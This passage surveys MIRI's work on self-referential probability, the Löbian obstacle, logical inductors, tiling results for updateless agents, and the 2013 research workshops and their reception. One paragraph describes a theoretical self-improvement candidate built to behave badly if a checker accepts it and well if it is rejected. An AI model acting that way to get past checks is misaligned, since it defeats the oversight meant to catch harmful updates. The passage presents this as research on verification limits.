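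Armstrong added a counterexample, because a theorem can be true even if one proof of it fails. Let F be the falsehood 0 = 1. The system can prove that "not F" has a probability close to 1 and that the probabilities of F and "not F" add up to 1. It can therefore prove that P('F') is less than 1 − a. An "if" sentence with a false first half is true, so the system also proves "if P('F') is at least 1 − a, then F". If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would then have to prove 0 = 1. The system can prove that 0 = 1 is improbable even though no consistent theory that includes arithmetic can prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

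The reflection principle gives a weaker form of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out. For any sentence S, the conditional "if P('S') is at least 0.95, then S" has a probability of at least 0.95. If P(S) is below 0.95, the "if" clause has probability 0, so the conditional has probability 1. Otherwise S itself has a probability of at least 0.95, and so does the conditional. For each sentence separately, then, an agent can be 95% confident that it will not go wrong by relying on a successor that has the same P and is 95% sure of the sentence. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) explores a more general form of trust, which adds to a theory the single statement that everything the theory proves has probability 1. There is some hope that this doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorems, because probability 1 does not entail truth.

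None of this shows that an agent would approve its successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with removing the objection but note that he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

### Probabilities that a computer can find

Three years later, MIRI researchers published an algorithm that treats probabilities as prices (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *Logical Induction*, 2016). Each sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its probability on day n is its price that day. A slow process publishes theorems one after another. A sequence of prices counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

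To set the day's prices, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's generalises, guarantees that such prices exist. The workshop's proof needed values for infinitely many sentences at once, but the algorithm prices only finitely many on a given day, so a brute-force search can get close enough. The argument about the sentence D is not a problem for the algorithm, because it may price a theorem too low at first and correct the price later. The prices become coherent only in the limit, and by the result of Mercier and colleagues no program can compute that limit outright.

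Logical inductors become accurate about their own prices in much the way that P is accurate about its own probabilities, with margins that shrink over time. In a list of sentences that a computer can generate efficiently, if the price of the nth sentence on day n lies between a and b with a little room to spare, then the statement that it lies in that range has a price close to $1 on the same day. If the price lies clearly outside the range, the statement has a price close to $0. For sentences of the form "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents", which resemble Yudkowsky's 30% sentence, the day-n price converges to 80 cents.

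Logical inductors also learn to trust the theory they start from, but only partly. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to expect that no proof with up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction. It never becomes certain of the general claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because it cannot rule out non-standard numbers, one of which might encode a "proof" of a contradiction.

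The theorem closest to the original problem concerns trust in one's future self. Roughly, given that a logical inductor will later assign a sentence a probability above 95%, it now assigns that sentence a probability of at least about 95%. Paradoxical sentences need an exception. Suppose a sentence says that the inductor will later assign it a probability below 50%. Given that the later probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor should not defer to that probability. The theorem allows for this by using a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one.

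This is a computable theory with a form of self-trust, and it comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's first condition. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, so we can't infer from its trust in its future beliefs whether it would modify its own code.

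### Agents that would leave themselves alone

Demski and colleagues take up that question for agents that use updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In their main example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, provided it foresees that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10, and under the usual decision theories you would refuse. Before the toss, though, you would have wanted to be someone who pays. An agent that foresees its own refusal therefore has a reason to rewrite itself, while an updateless agent doesn't have this reason because it already pays.

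In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible situation, in a single calculation. The proof that this agent tiles is very short. For every policy that includes rewriting itself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the second policy is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in advance and has no later self to trust. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

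Their main theorem is about a version that decides on one action at a time. It says that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, under five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other situation, and cannot force further modifications.
- Forcing a response is worth the same as only pretending to do so when the agent would respond that way anyway.
- The response that looks best in a later situation on its own also belongs to the best combination of responses.
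- The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule, though not what the rule will tell it to do.
- It expects to do at least as well by relying on whatever that rule picks later as it would with the best pair of responses.

Under these assumptions, an agent that rewrites itself gets at most the value of the best pair of responses, which it already expects to get by letting its later self decide. The third assumption is included because agents of this kind can fail to coordinate with themselves. For example, an agent might earn $10 for pressing a green button twice and $5 for pressing a red one twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again.

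The last assumption is the most questionable. As Demski and colleagues admit, it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The proof also needs an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations. They suggest that the workshop's framework could handle this without contradiction, but the framework is uncomputable, so the improved theorem would still be unrealistic. Logical induction isn't a ready substitute. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost arbitrary, and an updateless agent keeps returning to its earliest beliefs. A sentence listing all of today's prices is also far longer than any sentence the market has priced so far, so the inductor has no probabilities for its own possible states of belief. Demski and colleagues have proposed fixes, but the tiling theorem they hope for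 is still a conjecture. Yudkowsky's second condition is therefore only partly met, because the worked account of an agent with no wish to modify itself doesn't explain how such an agent could compute its beliefs.

Demski has stopped trying to get round Löb's theorem for agents that act on proofs. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join the project, he said that probabilistic results looked strong enough and needed "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thought it was a mistake to seek a proof that each action is safe, and preferred to prove safety properties of the whole system. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, had adapted the theorem for that purpose to reasoners with limited resources, though Demski hoped to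 replace it with a related result called Payor's lemma.

In the same call, Demski said he knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it. According to his *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), four people joined for the spring of 2025, and the weekly meetings have continued since. His mentor page at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers (*Abram Demski*), describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another. The first represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the second represents the progress of AI.

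The Löbian obstacle does not block today's self-improving AI systems, because they never try to prove that a successor is safe. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) contrasts these systems with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Developers have given up on such proofs and rely on statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

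Tests also have limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no checking program that always reaches a verdict can accept all genuine improvements and nothing else. As with D, the proof constructs a candidate that computes the checker's verdict on it, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. A checker can still be safe if it rejects some improvements, for instance by accepting only what it can prove, but that kind of agent faces the Löbian obstacle. A checker can be guaranteed to accept all improvements and nothing else if it has only a fixed number of candidates to consider and judges each by a test of limited length, but the guarantee then covers only improvements in the test score. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates in which every step raises that score and makes the system worse.

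## How was the result received, and what did the workshop start?

The draft went online on 22 March 2013, and Yudkowsky explained it two days later in a Less Wrong post, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. He offered the theorem as evidence that work on Friendly AI can also be good mathematics, hoping to interest some mathematicians. According to MIRI's April newsletter, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and several other professionals commented on the draft within hours. John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, wrote about it on Google+, where others shared his post 26 times, and then at greater length on his blog. Muehlhauser remarked in the newsletter that academics responded much faster to mathematics than to philosophy or technological forecasting.

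Readers on Less Wrong examined the result most closely. Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, worried that a one-way reflection principle was too weak. Nisan Stiennon, at Stanford, found the textbook version of Kakutani's theorem that the proof needs. Gary Drescher, an independent researcher, thought of the agent whose own reasoning leads it to reject the better of two actions. All three attended MIRI workshops before the end of the year.

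Christiano kept revising the draft until 2 April, according to MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013). On 15 October he presented the work at Harvard's logic seminar, and MIRI announced a video of the talk in *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). That month, in a conversation about MIRI's strategy (transcript on Open Philanthropy's website), Muehlhauser said that Christiano was writing a journal version. None seems to have appeared. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann (2014) still called the paper a preprint, and MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list that runs to 2018, still labels it a draft. The lack of a journal version matters little for the theorem, because its proof is short and readers checked it in public.

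### Good mathematics, but is it about AI?

Some readers who had expected nothing from MIRI changed their minds about its mathematics. One, V_V, admitted never having thought it would produce anything of scientific note. V_V found the theorem interesting in itself but could not see what it had to do with AI safety. Another reader thought MIRI much more likely to succeed in its mission than a few days before, though success still seemed unlikely. A third, equally surprised, said that a machine badly designed for improving itself would be much less scary.

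A reader called smoofra thought the institute was "barking up the wrong tree". Part of the complaint was that standard set theory is far stronger than an AI needs. Logicians have found that much weaker systems can prove a large share of ordinary theorems, and presumably everything needed for physics. Stiennon answered that the workshop's result applies to theories as simple as Peano arithmetic. The Löbian obstacle does too, so using a weaker theory of that kind does not avoid it. Smoofra also suspected that the hard part of building an AI is finding the right deductions, and that formalising and checking them is comparatively easy. Muehlhauser partly agreed. He called both difficulties huge and said that most of the work in Friendly AI was probably in the "AI" part.

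Christiano's defence didn't depend on which part was harder. He told Kawoomba, the reader who would have left the problem to the AI itself, that people might well build systems that modify themselves successfully in practice before anyone had a formalism in which "its goals stay the same" meant something precise. Evolution had done much the same in producing humans. But the good behaviour of such systems would be only an observed regularity, as it is for cities and economies, so Christiano wanted to develop the formalism first. He thought disaster less likely than Yudkowsky did, but likely enough that the problem deserved some thought.

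The most detailed criticism came from Jacob Steinhardt, who had attended the second workshop. He was replying to Muehlhauser, who argued on Less Wrong in November 2013 that theoretical research is inefficient, so newcomers can still make important discoveries quickly, and used Christiano's theorem as an example. Steinhardt said the theorem was interesting but that MIRI had "oversold" it. He said that people predict their own behaviour well enough without solving Löb's problem, and that he had seen no argument that AIs would be different. He added that computer scientists routinely prove things about programs, even though no general method can decide such questions for all programs.

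Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result's significance, and called his own work "plausibly but not obviously" a significant contribution. But he pointed out that people can do many things that nobody understands. No formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

Fallenstein argued for proofs with a thought experiment. A copy of Steinhardt's mind, running on a computer, tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself, judging the safety of each by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up with very different values, or to realise how sure it needed to be of each change and stop. As far as Fallenstein knew, only formally verified proofs could give that much confidence in each of billions of changes.

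Steinhardt suggested a way to get such proofs. A program could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record which groups might lead to which, including too many possibilities rather than too few. It could then check mechanically whether a proposed change to its decision rule was an improvement. Many good changes would fail the check, but since the program chooses its own changes, it could make only those it can verify. More generally, one could require a proof of safety with every change. Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started from exactly this requirement. The difficulty arises when the new version will itself act on proofs, because to approve it the program has to trust proofs it hasn't seen.

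They disagreed about which successors a machine would choose to build. Steinhardt's method suits successors whose behaviour their maker can roughly predict. It works much less well for successors built to think of things their maker can't. Neither of them had evidence on how much a machine would lose by doing without such successors.

In the October conversation Steinhardt had also doubted that mathematicians have the best skills for the job and that an AI has to be safe from the ground up. He argued that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in an AI's development they can add it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked whether an AI would necessarily be dangerous if it contained a vision system that had learned from data and whose inner workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky was happy to include such a system if it only formed beliefs about what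 it saw. He worried about parts that determine how the machine rewrites itself, since any rewriting could be a critical failure. He trusted statistics as long as conditions stayed the same, so after a thousand good draws from a barrel, he would bet on the next one. But he expected superintelligence to change the conditions in ways that no earlier test had covered.

### Other ways to let probability refer to itself

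Philosophers and logicians who worked on self-referential probability chose other methods. Catrin Campbell-Moore, then at LMU Munich, left some sentences neither true nor false, an approach described in the draft as unsatisfying for truth. Saul Kripke had made this approach precise in 1975. Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* applies his construction to a collection of possible worlds, where an agent in each world assigns probabilities to the others.

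Suppose a coin has landed heads in one world and tails in another, and the agent gives each world a probability of 1/2. At first, only sentences that don't mention probability have truth values. "Heads" is true in one of the two worlds, so at the next stage "the probability of heads is 1/2" becomes true in both. At the stage after that, it becomes true that this last sentence has probability 1. The process continues until a further stage would give no more sentences truth values. Yudkowsky's sentence W is "the probability of W is below 0.3". It can become true only after "not W" is true in worlds with a total probability above 0.7, and "not W" can become true only after W is true in worlds with a total probability of at least 0.3. Since each would have to wait for the other, W never gets a truth value, and one can say only that its probability lies between 0 and 1.

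The workshop's approach gives W a probability of exactly 0.3, which is much more specific than what Campbell-Moore's approach gives. Campbell-Moore's is more specific about the coin, because the agent can be certain that its probability for heads is exactly 1/2, whereas under the reflection principle it is certain only that this probability is within a margin of 1/2. Campbell-Moore also keeps a truth predicate in the language and argues that principles about probability should use it whenever they move between a sentence and its quotation.

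The 2022 preprint *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* treats probability as a relation between a quoted sentence and a number, and starts from the question of which basic laws should govern that relation. ("Typefree" means that the sentences which receive probabilities may themselves mention probability.) The four in Berkeley had instead proved that a suitable function exists and then taken their reflection axioms from it. No program can list those axioms, because such a list could be used to approximate P, which is impossible. So nobody can derive theorems from them as one can from the axioms of arithmetic, which is how an axiomatic theory of probability is meant to be used.

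The draft also raised a question about the truth-teller, a relative of the liar that says "This sentence is true". qmaurmann set out to analyse it by proving a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. If "true" means "provable", the sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so the theory proves "if the sentence is provable, then it holds". By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves the sentence. In the probabilistic version, K is equivalent to "P('K') > 1/2", and the reflection principle allows K to have probability 0, 1/2 or 1 without favouring any of them. If P(K) is 1, the principle makes the value of the symbol P('K') greater than 1/2, so K has probability 1, which agrees with the assumption. If P(K) is 0, the same reasoning gives K probability 0. A value of exactly 1/2 is also possible because the principle then leaves open on which side of 1/2 the symbol's value falls.

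### The workshops of 2013

By the time the draft appeared, MIRI had already arranged a second workshop, and it held five in 2013.

| Dates | Place | People | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–24 April | Berkeley | 12 | Reflection principle, cooperation between programs, Löbian obstacle |
| 8–14 July | Berkeley | 8 | Löbian obstacle, probabilities for mathematical statements |
| 7–13 September | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
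| 23–29 November | Oxford | 11 | Reflective agents, probabilistic logic |
| 14–20 December | Berkeley | 13 | Löbian obstacle, probabilistic logic |

In March, MIRI announced that eight newcomers would join the original four at the April workshop until 11 April, and that the four would then continue alone. (In one version of *Research Workshops*, MIRI wrongly calls this the third workshop and repeats July's participants under it.) On 11 April, about 50 people came to a party in San Francisco to celebrate the institute's new name and its new focus on mathematics. Qiaochu Yuan, one of the newcomers, explained to them the Löbian obstacle and how the probabilistic logic might lead to a solution. Another newcomer, Daniel Dewey, had named the obstacle the "Löbstacle".

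The April group found a better version of the reflection principle, but MIRI's list still describes it as "being written up". The group also improved parametric polymorphism, Fallenstein's approach to the obstacle. It uses a theory with a symbol k for an unspecified whole number. Under the theory's axioms, if k is above 0, any statement the theory proves is true once k is replaced with k − 1 in that statement. A parent and its successor can then share axioms, though the parent's guarantee has to cover one step more than the successor's.

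The third product was a paper, "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", which built on earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire. Suppose the two players, each tempted to betray the other, are programs that can read each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, neither will ever finish. A program can instead look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise betray. When this program plays against a copy of itself, let S be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If S has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so S is true. This reasoning can be formalized in the theory the programs use for their proofs, so that theory proves "if S is provable, then S". By Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stops an agent from trusting its successor, the theory then proves S, and the programs cooperate. A program that always betrays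 can't exploit them, because a sound theory contains no proof that it will cooperate.

Steinhardt was unimpressed by this line of work too. He compared it to his high school pastime of inventing mathematical objects and studying their properties, and said that new theorems come easily in a field that nobody else works in. Christiano granted that it was a toy problem where one should expect fast progress, but thought it would pass for normal theoretical computer science if it produced a nice theorem.

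In July, Demski and Will Sawin, of Princeton, proved that a natural way of learning about mathematics has an unwelcome side effect. A Π1 statement says that every number passes some test that a computer can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. A Π2 statement says that for every number there is another such that the two together pass a test of this kind, for instance that beyond every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. One might want a program to raise its probability for a Π1 statement as it sees more examples, so that its probability for every true Π1 statement approaches 1. According to MIRI's *New report*, any such program that is also reasonably coherent will give some short, true Π2 statements probabilities as close to 0 as you like.

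A self-referential sentence shows why. Let G be equivalent to the Π2 statement "after every step, there is a later step at which the program gives G a probability below 0.01".

- Suppose G is false. Then from some step on, the program always gives G at least 0.01. That it does so is a true Π1 statement, because one can check each step by running the program, and so its probability approaches 1. But it contradicts G, so the probability of G must approach 0, and the program will eventually give G less than 0.01 after all.
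- So G is true. The program therefore gives it less than 0.01 again and again, and its probability cannot settle on anything higher than 0.01.

This result does not apply to the logical inductors of 2016, because they never become certain of some true Π1 statements, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

At the September workshop on decision theory, the participants collected well-posed problems, extended LaVictoire's work on cooperation and made some progress in formalising updateless decision theory. In its announcement, MIRI invited anyone with a strong mathematical background to apply, and promised to tell applicants about later workshops long before the public. MIRI had used the 2012 workshop to test what a team of four could do in a week, and a year later it was also using workshops to find people.

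The participants in Oxford, including Campbell-Moore, looked for initial probabilities for a reasoner that does not already know every consequence of its axioms. They continued in December, joined by Baez. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* describes a case where Demski's proposal, the best one until then, fails. Suppose you learn that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have some property, and nothing else about it. If someone picks one of these numbers by a formula unrelated to the property, you would expect about a 90% chance that it has the property, but Demski's method gives a different answer.

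The participants also changed how they worked in December, setting aside time to write during the workshop and in the days after it. They produced seven short, rough papers. Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, and MIRI did not release Sawin and Demski's proof until December 2014.

Nine past participants met for the seventh workshop in May 2014. In 2015 MIRI ran six shorter introductory workshops outside the numbered series. The eighth numbered workshop took place in August 2016. *Logical Induction* has five authors, and all of them attended, including Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, who had first come to a workshop in April 2013. The ninth and last workshop began on 11 November 2016, exactly four years after the first.
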